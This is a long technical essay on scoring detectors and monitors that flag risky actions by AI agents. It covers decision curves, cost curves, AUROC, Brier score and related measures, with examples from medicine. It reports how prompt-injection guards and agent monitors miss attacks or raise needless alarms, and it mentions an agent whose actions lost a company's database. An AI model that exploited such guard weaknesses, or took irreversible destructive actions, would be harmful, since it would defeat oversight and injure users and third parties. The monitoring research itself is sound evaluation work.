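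A decision curve can also include the cost of running the detector. In medicine, an evaluator asks how many tests would be acceptable to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30, the evaluator subtracts 1/30 from the net benefit at every threshold. Suppose each check by a guard model costs 5 cents and a correct flag saves $200. The deduction is then 0.00025, which hardly changes A's net benefit. But if only 0.1% of actions were failures, no detector could have a net benefit above 0.001, and the same deduction would be a quarter of that maximum.

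The two counts and N also have to refer to the same unit. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that false alarms often burden people once per task, whereas researchers measure them per row of data. If a harmless task has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. An evaluator who used 5% as the share of harmless tasks interrupted would understate that share by a factor of eight.

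A has a higher net benefit than B at every threshold in the table because it makes fewer errors of both kinds. Each detector's flags are fixed, like the results of a yes-or-no medical test. If the detectors reported probabilities instead, lowering the threshold would change which actions they flag, and their curves might cross. Plain net benefit would still give every failure the same weight.

### A curve that counts harm

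To include severity, replace the number of failures caught with the harm they would have done:

severity-weighted net benefit = (harm caught − false-alarm cost × false alarms)/N

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that decision curve analysis always takes its values from the threshold, but net benefit can be calculated with values from elsewhere. Here they come from the severity weights of 1, 10 and 100. The unit is the harm of one minor failure, and the horizontal axis shows the harm of a false alarm in that unit instead of a probability.

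The 200 failures would do 1,550 units of harm. A catches 882 units and B catches 1,455.

| Cost of a false alarm | A | B | Flag all | Flag none | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0 | Flag all |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.136 | 0.057 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.048 | −0.825 | 0 | B |
| 1.5 | 0.015 | −0.002 | −1.315 | 0 | A |
| 2 | −0.010 | −0.051 | −1.805 | 0 | Flag none |

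The lines for flag all and B cross when 1,550 − 9,800*c* = 1,455 − 980*c*, where *c* is the cost of a false alarm, so *c* = 95/8,820 = 0.011. The lines for B and A cross at *c* = 573/490 = 1.17, and A's line reaches zero at *c* = 882/490 = 1.80. Flagging everything for review is therefore best when a false alarm costs less than 0.011 units. B is best from 0.011 to 1.17, A from 1.17 to 1.80, and full autonomy above 1.80.

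B is best over a range in which the cost of a false alarm varies about a hundredfold, so its advantage is less fragile than its 83-unit lead at a cost of 1 suggests. That advantage also depends on the weight of an irreversible failure. At a weight of 1,000, B is best for any false-alarm cost from 0.011 to 10.7, and "flag none" is best above that. A is never best once an irreversible failure counts for more than about 255 minor ones.

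The crossing points also help check the weights. In the example, a minor failure takes a minute to fix and counts for 1 unit. If a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, it counts for 2 units, and the curve shows that using no detector is best. But on that scale, an outage that takes an engineer an eight-hour day to fix should count for 480 units, and its weight in the example is only 10. A team that found it absurd to use no detector would have good reason to revise the weights.

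If a detector reports probabilities, its separate thresholds for minor, serious and irreversible failures also change along the weighted curve. Each threshold equals *c*/(*c* + harm), where *c* is the penalty for a false alarm, so all three fall as *c* falls.

### Why a detector can be worse than no detector

A plain decision curve can fall below either default line, and there is a simple reason in each case. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, rewrites net benefit as

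net benefit = (share flagged)/(1 − *p*ₜ) × (precision − *p*ₜ)

Net benefit is positive only when precision, the failure rate among flagged actions, is higher than the threshold. Otherwise, the flagged actions are not risky enough to justify review. Hoessly similarly shows that a detector has a higher net benefit than flagging every action only when the failure rate among the actions it passes is lower than the threshold.

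This explains the limits of A's useful range. The upper limit is its precision, 27%, and the lower limit is the failure rate among the actions it passes, 0.2% (20 of 9,330). In the biopsy example, 11% of the men with a negative marker had cancer (3 of 28), and the marker's line crosses the line for universal biopsy at that threshold.

Decision curve analysis also shows why a useful detector can become useless where failures are rarer. If only 0.1% of actions were failures and A's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would be 1.8%. That is just below the 2% threshold for a cost ratio of 50, so full autonomy would be slightly better than using A.

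### Dependence on calibration

Decision curves penalize a model that ranks cases well but puts its probabilities on the wrong scale. Some have criticized this, but Vickers and colleagues defend it in their 2019 guide. If a model divided all its risks by ten, its AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy. Net benefit would fall because missed biopsies would leave patients worse off.

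Hoessly connects each direction of error in estimated risk with one of the default lines. A model that overestimates risk flags too many safe cases, which can push its precision below the threshold and make it worse than treating nobody. A model that underestimates risk misses too many dangerous cases and can become worse than treating everybody, most likely at low thresholds. Underestimation is therefore the main danger for failure detectors when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

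Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, found that guards against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI system in the text it reads, severely underestimated the probability of an attack. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks in their tests at a threshold of 50%. It gave those missed attacks an average probability of 1.07%, so at least 45% of them would still pass at a threshold of 2%. Rescaling the probabilities on separate data raised that average to 29% but didn't change the ranking.

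An evaluator can distinguish poor calibration from poor ranking by drawing a second curve that uses the best cut-off at each cost ratio, chosen on separate labeled data. NIST uses a similar approach. If the second curve is also low, rescaling the detector's scores won't help much.

### Should sampling error affect the choice?

Many published decision curves have no confidence intervals. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance is the wrong criterion when someone has to choose. Their example is a person hurrying home who has records of two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. The faster route is the better choice even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because the person can't wait for more data.

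The same argument favors B when a false alarm counts as 1 unit. B's lead is 83 units over 10,000 actions. The standard error is roughly 250, mostly because A's six irreversible misses account for 600 units. The chance that B is really better is only somewhat above one half, and this estimate doesn't allow for the possibility that B caught all ten irreversible failures by luck. B is still the better choice for a team that must decide today with no other information.

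There are still reasons to report the uncertainty. The 2008 paper suggested confidence intervals for cases where a model would replace an accepted practice, and Hoessly recommends showing uncertainty on the curve. A company that already uses A, for instance, should include the cost of switching in the comparison, and it may prefer to test further first. If the true lead is 83 units, a test would need about 360,000 ordinary actions for the lead to be twice its standard error. Staging extra irreversible failures would be much cheaper than running that many ordinary actions.

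Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value does not solve the problem of overfitting. Vickers and colleagues describe a model with 20 variables made of random numbers, fitted to 500 patients of whom 10% have the disease. When tested on the same patients, the model will typically have an AUROC of about 0.70, although its true AUROC is 0.50. A decision curve drawn from those patients could make it look useful. Developers of failure detectors can make a similar mistake by choosing a cut-off on the same actions they use for the final test. Vickers and colleagues found that repeated cross-validation, which tests each case with a model fitted to other cases, generally corrected the curve best at thresholds of 15% to 35%.

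### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A patient who chooses a threshold for a biopsy bears most of the consequences, but a company that chooses one for its agent may not. When PocketOS lost its database, some of the harm fell on car rental companies and their customers, who had no say in how closely anyone supervised the agent.

Counting only the company's losses can reverse the choice of detector. Suppose the company bears 10 of the 100 units of harm from an irreversible failure and other people bear the remaining 90. If a false alarm costs the company 1 unit, its own gain over 10,000 actions is 32 units with A and −425 with B, so it will choose A. If everyone's harm is counted, the gains are 392 and 475, so B is better. A misses six irreversible failures, which put 540 units of harm on other people. The company's curve would be correct for the company but would leave out the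 harm its customers care about. One remedy is to publish two curves, one with the company's losses and one with everybody's.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, object more generally that decision curves assume people maximize expected utility, when they routinely don't. They rebuild the method around the regret people would feel after a wrong choice. Vickers, who co-wrote the regret paper, also acknowledges in the 2016 paper that an anxious doctor may order a biopsy for a low-risk patient, and recommends studying how doctors use a model. Software can apply a threshold without anxiety, so for agents the problem lies mainly with whoever sets the threshold and whoever reviews the flags.

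A flag also prevents harm only if the reviewer responds to it correctly. In medicine, the threshold accounts for treatment that doesn't always work. According to the 2019 guide, if a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% and gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect, it is worth taking only for patients whose heart attack risk is at least 10%. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%.

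The same calculation works for reviews. In the earlier example, a review costs $4 and a missed failure does $204 of damage. If reviewers stop every flagged failure, the threshold is 4/204, or 2%. If they stop only half, the threshold rises to 4/102, or 3.9%, and the cost ratio falls from 50 to 24.5. Flag all then has a net benefit of −0.02, so reviewing everything becomes worse than reviewing nothing. A's net benefit falls only from 0.0170 to 0.0160, but each unit of net benefit is now worth $98 instead of $200, so A's value per action falls by more than half, from $3.40 to $1.57. Net benefits calculated for different reviewers are therefore not comparable until they are converted to the same unit.

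Flagging every action may be even worse than this for agents if reviewers tire as they do in Turan's simulation. A hospital that biopsies every eligible man schedules staff for it, but an agent can propose actions much faster than anyone can read them.

An intervention can also break a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, tested models that criticize an agent partway through a task. Intervening consistently made results worse where agents usually succeeded, and improved them slightly but reliably where agents usually failed. They recommend a small pilot to estimate how often intervention rescues a failing run and how often it disrupts a successful one. If every run counts equally, intervening is worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds the disruption rate divided by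 the sum of the two rates. With a rescue rate of 20% and a disruption rate of 30%, that threshold would be 60%.

### Evidence from agent monitors and guards

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a decision curve for an agent monitor or a language-model guard, though some studies come close.

*NEXUS* (2026) tests a guard that checks an agent's plans, using 25 settings of the weights on safety and needless blocking. The same thresholds were best in all 25, because moving them didn't change how many unsafe plans the guard caught or how many safe ones it blocked. On a test set of 128 synthetic plans, the guard caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 safe ones. All six plans it missed were in the most severe category, those it should have blocked outright, so a severity-weighted decision curve would be lower than an unweighted one. Any curve would also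 be very uncertain, because the false-alarm rate is estimated from a single false alarm.

Lan and colleagues' results are enough to sketch a decision curve. At a cut-off of 50%, GPT-5.5, a general language model, caught 83% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless inputs. Jev, a model that its developer trained to give calibrated probabilities, caught 35% and flagged 5%. If 2% of inputs were attacks and these rates held, GPT-5.5 would be the best policy at thresholds from 0.4% to 10.6%, Jev from there to 13%, and letting everything through above that. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model would not be best at any threshold, because at the 50% cut-off it flagged 10% of harmless inputs and only 7% of attacks, although its AUROC was 0.757. Lower cut-offs could change these results, and the benchmark's deliberately difficult inputs may not resemble ordinary ones.

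The researchers found that every guard had to pass more than 91.8% of inputs to an AI reviewer for the whole system to miss no more than 1% of attacks, and the system still blocked at least 40% of harmless inputs. With illustrative costs of 1 for wrongly blocking an input, 100 for missing an attack and 0.5 for a review, the average cost was 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking every input without a review would have cost only 0.12, because 88% of the inputs were attacks. A flag-all line on a decision curve makes this problem with the test set obvious.

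*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest equivalent to a decision curve, for monitors of simulated robots. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot stops, resets and tries the task again. The paper compares each monitor's expected cost per completed task with the cost of never intervening, which is the flag-none line. In 15 comparisons, no monitor had a clearly lower expected cost than never intervening, although five standard measures of detection and timing gave favorable results for the same monitors in 61 of 75 cases.

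One of the monitors tracks how long the robot has gone without making progress. With one of the two robot models, it caught 88% of failures and raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful attempts. It would have broken even at a false alarm rate of 1.01%. Its alarms came late, so a correct one saved only 87 steps on average, worth 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start over. These values imply a threshold probability of 1.24/(1.24 + 0.09), or 93%. The monitor's precision was only 66%, so by Hoessly's condition it had to do worse than never intervening.

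Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also varied the value assigned to time, which gives four points on a curve. As the value of a typical successful attempt rose from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 of a reset, the monitor's extra cost per completed task fell from 0.087 to 0.055 of a reset without reaching zero. With a deliberately weakened robot model, a different monitor had a lower cost than never intervening in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed. Replacing the reset with a short scripted recovery cut the extra cost of alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but even then no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening in the main tests.

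Every failure in these simulations was a robot running out of time, and none did any damage. Missing one was therefore much less serious than a needless reset, the opposite of the situation at PocketOS. If some of the failures had broken the robot or injured someone, the same alarms could have been well worth the needless resets.

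## What cost ratios do standard summary scores assume?

Expected cost and net benefit both need a cost ratio, but most published evaluations of classifiers don't mention one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to identify the measures used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. Among the papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 56% at ICML, a general conference, and 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, which covers health, 79% reported AUROC. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or log loss, which score the stated probabilities. The researchers checked only a few papers by hand, so these percentages are approximate.

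An evaluator can compute any of these measures without choosing a cost ratio, but each one implicitly assumes something about it. Accuracy corresponds to the expected cost at a ratio of 1. AUROC, the Brier score and log loss correspond to averages of the expected cost over many ratios, each with a different weighting of the ratios.

### Cost curves

To average over cost ratios, we need a scale to spread them along. Let a false alarm cost *c* and let the net cost of a miss be 1 − *c*. Researchers call *c* the cost proportion. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the threshold probability, 1/(1 + cost ratio). With π for the prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, as before,

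expected cost at *c* = (1 − *c*) × π × *m* + *c* × (1 − π) × *f*

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, proposed plotting a classifier's expected cost over the full range of costs and prevalences. Their horizontal axis combines the two, but plotting against *c* alone works the same way. A detector with fixed flags is a straight line. Detector A's line rises from 0.002 at *c* = 0, where only its misses count, to 0.049 at *c* = 1, where only its false alarms count. The line for flag all rises from 0 to 0.98, and the line for flag none falls from 0.02 to 0. Of the three, A's line is lowest for *c* between 0.2% and 27%, the same range in which A has the highest decision curve. A detector that reports probabilities has one line for each possible threshold, and its cost curve follows the lowest line at each *c*.

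The area under a cost curve is the average cost when every *c* is equally likely. Equal steps in *c* are very unequal steps in the cost ratio, so this average gives high ratios little weight. Half of the scale covers ratios below 1, where a needless pause is worse than a missed failure. Only 9% covers ratios above 10, and 2% covers ratios above 50.

For a detector with fixed flags, the graph against *c* is a straight line, so the average is the value at the midpoint, where the costs are equal. That value is half the detector's error rate, which is 0.0255 for A and 0.01 for flag none. Averaging evenly over *c* therefore gives the same conclusion as accuracy, that flagging nothing is better than using A.

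### The weights inside AUROC

AUROC also averages over cost ratios, but with weights that come from the detector. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that for a calibrated detector

AUROC = 1 − *L* / (2π(1 − π))

Each action has a value of *c*, which is the probability of failure that the detector gives it. *L* is the average, over all actions, of the detector's expected cost at that *c* with the best threshold. A detector that gives many actions a score of 1% is therefore graded largely at a cost ratio of 99, and one that gives many actions a score of 20% is graded largely at a ratio of 4.

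Hand calls this incoherent. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the problem, so it should not change with the detector.

Two invented detectors show the effect. Both score the usual 10,000 actions, of which 200 are failures. The narrow detector identifies 100 failures with certainty but can't distinguish the other 100 from the harmless actions. The broad detector clears 4,900 harmless actions with certainty but can't distinguish the failures from the other 4,900 harmless actions.

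| | Narrow detector | Broad detector |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 100% for 100 actions, 1.0% for the rest | 3.9% for 5,100 actions, 0% for the rest |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cost ratio that determines its AUROC | 98 | 24.5 |
| Lowest total cost at a ratio of 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Lowest total cost at a ratio of 98 | 9,800 | 4,900 |

Each detector also has some weight at *c* = 0 or *c* = 1, but it makes no costly errors there. The two have the same AUROC only because the formula uses a different cost ratio for each. At a shared ratio of 10, the narrow detector costs half as much as the broad one. The two cost the same at 49, and at 98 the narrow detector costs twice as much as the broad one and at least as much as reviewing every action.

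Hand found a reversal in real data too, using two simple models that predicted which bank customers would be good ones. One model had the higher AUROC, 0.591 to 0.567, but the other scored slightly better when both were evaluated with the same cost weights. Neither model was much better than chance, so the example shows that reversals happen but not that they matter much in practice.

### The H-measure

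Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies the same weights to every detector. It uses them to average the lowest achievable cost across cost ratios, then rescales the result so that a useless detector scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Ideally, the evaluator chooses the weights from knowledge of the problem. For evaluators who lack that knowledge, Hand proposed a default, Beta(2,2), with weights proportional to *c*(1 − *c*). The weight is highest at equal costs and falls to zero at both extremes, because Hand thought few real problems would give extreme ratios as much weight as moderate ones. Hand acknowledged that this choice was arbitrary but argued that sharing it at least allows fair comparisons. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) report that the measure has been widely adopted.

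The default weighting is a poor fit for failure detectors because it puts only 2.3% of the weight on cost ratios above 10 and 0.1% on ratios above 50. With these weights, the narrow detector scores 0.50 and the broad one 0.002. When a miss costs 98 times as much as a false alarm, using the broad detector costs half as much as reviewing everything, but its score would lead a reader to think it worthless.

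*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes a different default weighting for data in which one class is rare. The weights peak where *c* equals the prevalence, which is a cost ratio of 49 in the running example. But they are still spread so widely that about 26% of the total falls on ratios below 1, and the broad detector's score rises only to about 0.03.

### Two defenses of AUROC

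Hand's result assumes that people use the best threshold for each cost ratio. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, consider this too optimistic, since the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, and that the cost ratio has nothing to do with it. On a scale that combines costs with prevalence, the expected cost is then

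(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

with the same weights for every detector. This removes the inconsistency, but only by describing someone who ignores costs when setting the threshold. Even a perfect ranking has an expected cost of 1/4, because many of the random thresholds are bad ones. A team that has decided a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm has no reason to choose its threshold this way.

Flach and colleagues also show that the H-measure is a rescaled area under a cost curve, apart from its Beta weights and how it handles prevalence. They see no stronger reason to use Beta(2,2) weights than equal weights.

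AUROC makes more sense when reviewers have a quota. If they can check only the most suspicious 5% of actions, each detector's threshold is the score at which its top 5% begins, so thresholds can reasonably differ between detectors. Flores and colleagues prove that the cost ratio also stops affecting how the detectors rank. Every detector raises the same number of flags, so each extra failure caught means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm, regardless of their costs.

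In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate ...*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accept AUROC for this kind of screening only while the quota is unknown. If every quota from 0% to 100% is equally likely, a detector's average recall is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC, or 0.745 for both the narrow and the broad detector. Few teams are as likely to review 95% of an agent's actions as 5%. Once the quota is known, Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend counting errors at that quota, as Advani did. With a quota of 5%, the narrow detector would catch about 52% of failures and the broad one about 10%. With a quota of 50%, the narrow detector would catch 75% and the broad one 98%.

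### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability of failure and what happened, counting a failure as 1 and a harmless action as 0. A harmless action given a probability of 0.30 adds 0.09, and a failure given the same probability adds 0.49. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probabilities.

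It is also an average over cost ratios. Suppose a detector flags an action whenever its score *s* is at least *c*, which is the best rule if the scores are calibrated. Now let *c* run evenly from 0 to 1:

- A harmless action causes a false alarm for every *c* up to *s*, at a cost of *c* each time. The average cost is the integral of *c* from 0 to *s*, which is *s*²/2.
- A failure causes a miss for every *c* above *s*, at a cost of 1 − *c* each time. The average cost is the integral of 1 − *c* from *s* to 1, which is (1 − *s*)²/2.

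Each result is half the squared gap, so the average expected cost is half the Brier score. Millard and colleagues, in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, set the two costs to 2*c* and 2(1 − *c*), so their average equals the Brier score. Flores and colleagues use *c* and 1 − *c* but still state that the average equals the Brier score. They omit a factor of 2 that appears in their own proof, though a constant factor doesn't change any ranking.

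A Brier curve plots the expected cost against *c*, with the threshold set to *c* and the costs doubled in this way. The area under it is the Brier score. A cost curve uses the best threshold at each *c*, so on the same scale it is never above the Brier curve. Any gap between them is the extra cost caused by poor calibration. For example, suppose the broad detector reported 7.8% instead of 3.9% for its 5,100 suspicious actions. Its ranking, AUROC and cost curve would stay the same. But at a cost ratio of 19, where the threshold is 5%, it would raise 4,900 false alarms, while passing everything would cost only as much as 3,800 false alarms.

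### Log loss

Log loss, also a proper scoring rule, is −ln(*s*) for a failure and −ln(1 − *s*) for a harmless action, averaged over all actions. It comes from the same calculation as the Brier score if we first divide every cost by *c*(1 − *c*). The loss for a failure is then the integral of 1/*c* from *s* to 1, which is −ln(*s*), and the loss for a harmless action is the integral of 1/(1 − *c*) from 0 to *s*, which is −ln(1 − *s*).

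Log loss divides the weight by *c*(1 − *c*), which puts far more weight on extreme cost ratios than the Brier score does. The Brier score gives 41% of its weight to cost ratios from 1 to 10, 8% to those from 10 to 100 and 0.9% to those from 100 to 1,000. Log loss gives all three ranges equal weight.

This makes log loss better at distinguishing a low score from a very low one. Suppose one detector gives a failure a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.01%. The squared gaps are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, while the log losses are 4.6 and 9.2. The difference matters to a team with a cost ratio of 1,000, because its threshold is 0.1% and only the first detector would have flagged the failure. But the equal weighting has no upper limit, so ratios from a million to ten million count as much as those from 1 to 10, and a single failure with a score of exactly 0 makes the log loss infinite.

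### Restricting the range

In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues repeated the simulation behind this objection, in which 20% of patients have the disease. Four of its eight tests and policies show the problem:

| | Brier score | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | Brier score limited to thresholds from 5% to 20% |
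|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The figures for the highly sensitive test match those of a test that catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags half of the healthy patients. Its Brier score is twice as bad as that of treating nobody, but the test is the best of the eight options at a threshold of 5%.

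Flores and colleagues accept the objection but keep the method, averaging only over a plausible range from *a* to *b*. In the simulation, this bounded score ranked the options almost exactly as net benefit at 5% did. The one exception was treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

The calculation is the same as before, with *c* running evenly from *a* to *b*. Take a range from 0.01 to 0.10, which covers cost ratios from 99 down to 9:

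- A harmless action with a score of 0.30 causes a false alarm at every *c* in the range, so its average cost is the average *c*, 0.055.
- A failure with a score of 0.005 causes a miss at every *c* in the range, so its average cost is 1 − 0.055 = 0.945.
- A harmless action with a score of 0.04 causes a false alarm only for values of *c* up to 0.04. Its average cost is (0.04² − 0.01²)/(2 × 0.09) = 0.008.

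The formula in Flores and colleagues' theorem omits the 2 here as well, so it gives 0.11 and 1.89 for the first two actions.

A harmless action with a score of 0.99 gets the same penalty of 0.055 as one with a score of 0.30, because 0.30 is already high enough for everyone in the range to flag it. The bounded score is still proper, but it doesn't distinguish between scores on the same side of the range. Someone with a cost ratio of 1,000 couldn't rely on it, because it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.5% should have been 0.05%.

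The choice of weights can change the impression a detector makes even when it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose that A and B each report the true failure rate among the actions they flag and among those they pass. These are 27% and 0.2% for A, and 13% and 0.6% for B. The table rescales each measure so that 0 means no better than ignoring the detector and 1 means perfect:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
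| Expected cost at a ratio of 50 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Brier score limited to 1%–10% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Log loss | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| H-measure with Beta(2,2) | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Detector A removes 85% of the avoidable cost at a ratio of 50, but a reader who saw only its Brier score or H-measure would probably conclude that it hardly works. AUROC nearly matches the first row because, for a detector with only two scores, AUROC describes performance at a cost ratio of (1 − π)/π, where π is the prevalence. Here that ratio is 49, which is close to 50 by coincidence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same AUROC would describe performance at a ratio of 999.

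### A case in which the ranking changes

Flores and colleagues also applied the bounded score to predictions of breast cancer. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but guidelines disagree on whether the risk threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regression models with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained one XGBoost version with an internal decision threshold of 2%.

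| | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score limited to 1.66%–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost with a 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The last model has by far the worst Brier score, but its cost is 18% lower than the others' in the range where doctors disagree. Moderate changes to the range didn't affect this result. The bounded figures are so small that they are probably totals over the range rather than averages, but this doesn't affect the comparison. All four models are weak, with AUROCs near 0.6, so the case shows how much the choice of score can matter rather than how well anyone can predict breast cancer.

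Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, reduce the influence of implausible cost ratios without bounding the range. They keep the whole scale but use Beta weights that peak where an expert thinks the threshold should be. For a calibrated model, their score, once rescaled, reduces to the H-measure. Flores and colleagues object that the expert must also say how widely the weights should spread around the peak, which is hard to judge. The two end points of a bounded range are easier to explain, and decision curve analysis already requires them. However, the weight drops abruptly at each end point. With a range of 1% to 10%, a threshold of 9.9% gets full weight and one of 10.1% gets none.

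### Why not average net benefit?

Someone who has already drawn a decision curve might prefer to average its height over the plausible range. The result can differ from the bounded Brier score. Millard and colleagues write BC(*t*) for the height of the Brier curve at a threshold *t*, and prove that

net benefit = π − BC(*t*) / (2(1 − *t*))

For A at a cost ratio of 50, BC(*t*) is 0.0058 and the net benefit is 0.0170, as before. At any one threshold, BC(*t*) is the only part of the formula that differs between detectors, so the two measures always rank detectors in the same order. But when we average over thresholds, dividing by 1 − *t* gives extra weight to the costs at high thresholds, increasing them by 1% at a threshold of 1% and by 100% at a threshold of 50%.

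Net benefit fixes the net cost of a miss at 1 and lets the cost of a false alarm vary, while the Brier curve fixes the sum of the two costs. A fixed sum suits a team that knows how much damage a failure would do but not how much a review costs. In the earlier example, the damage was $204 and a review cost $4, so the net cost of a miss was $200 and a false alarm cost $4. If a review cost $10, those costs would be $194 and $10, which still add up to $204.

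Millard and colleagues conclude that neither assumption holds in general. One of their examples is prostate biopsy for men of different ages. An older man loses fewer years of life from a missed cancer and has a higher risk of complications from a needless biopsy, so the cost of a miss falls with age while the cost of a false alarm rises. This is closer to the Brier curve's assumption, but the sum of the two costs stays fixed only if one falls by as much as the other rises.

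For failure detectors, the difference between the two averages is usually small. When the flags are fixed, averaging over a range of thresholds ranks detectors the same way as using a single cost ratio. For thresholds from 1% to 10%, that ratio is 17.2 for the Brier curve and 16.9 for net benefit, so the two averages will rarely rank detectors differently. For thresholds from 1% to 50%, the ratios are 2.9 and 2.5. A third assumption, that the cost of a false alarm is fixed while the harm from a miss varies, makes more difference. It applies when the same reviewers watch a test system and a live one, and it raises the equivalent ratio for the 1% to 10% range to 24.6.

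### Averaging when failures differ in harm

All these scores count every failure equally at a given cost ratio, so A beats B on all of them. To include severity, we can average the severity-weighted cost over a range of false-alarm costs. Let *x* be the cost of a false alarm relative to the harm of a minor failure. With the weights of 1, 10 and 100, A's total cost is 668 + 490*x* and B's is 95 + 980*x*.

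| Values of *x* | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2, spread evenly | 1,183 | 1,124 |
| 0.1 to 3, spread evenly | 1,428 | 1,614 |
| 0.1 to 3, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 1,086 | 931 |

Extending the range from 2 to 3 puts A ahead. Keeping the longer range but spreading the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, as log loss does with cost ratios, puts B ahead again. Two evaluators could therefore agree on the severity weights and on the lowest and highest plausible cost of a false alarm, and still disagree about which detector is better.

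## How can an agent's choices and its uncertainty be scored together?

The comparisons so far have been between detectors that watch the same 10,000 actions. Developers often have to compare whole systems, each with its own agent and detector, and different agents make different mistakes. A fair score for a system has to count both how often the agent makes mistakes and how well the detector warns of them.

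### Each agent sets its own test

Suppose a company replaces its agent with a cheaper one. The new agent makes the same 200 mistakes, plus 200 new ones so obvious that detector A flags them all. A's recall rises from 90% to 95% and its precision from 27% to 44%, but the company is worse off because it has to review 200 more actions.

Expected cost at net prices doesn't show this either, because it stays at $5,960 while the full cost, which includes the cost of correct flags, rises from $6,760 to $7,560.

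Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) created the same situation in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, using an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 test images. When they counted 300 of its least confident correct answers as wrong, accuracy fell to 92.3%, but the AUROC for detecting its errors rose from 0.937 to 0.981. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that such AUROCs are not comparable between models, because each model's mistakes define a different classification problem.

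*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) objects that this effect is likely only in artificial examples. Across 484 real image classifiers, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that AUROC doesn't generally favor inaccurate models. But someone choosing between two agents still needs to know which will cost less, and AUROC doesn't measure that.

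### A price for rejecting an answer

In a 1957 paper on character recognition, Chow let a machine reject its own answer. The simplest version of Chow's cost assigns 0 to an accepted answer that is right, 1 to an accepted answer that is wrong, and γ to any rejected answer. For an agent, accepting means letting an action run and rejecting means flagging it for review. If a review costs $4 and a missed failure costs $204, γ is 4/204, or 1/51, which equals the earlier threshold probability.

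The average cost depends on two quantities. Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts, and selective risk is the average cost of errors among those accepted answers:

average cost = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × γ

With the original agent, detector A lets 9,330 of the 10,000 actions run, so its coverage is 93.3%. Twenty of those actions are failures, so its selective risk is 0.21%. The average cost per action is 0.0033 times the cost of a missed failure, or $0.68, which again gives a total of $6,760. The same formula gives $7,560 for the cheaper agent, so it ranks the two systems correctly.

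### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Researchers who don't want to choose a rejection cost usually report the AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. To draw the curve, they sort the answers from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage. The AURC is the average height of the curve, so lower is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that rejecting answers in random order gives an AURC equal to the overall error rate.

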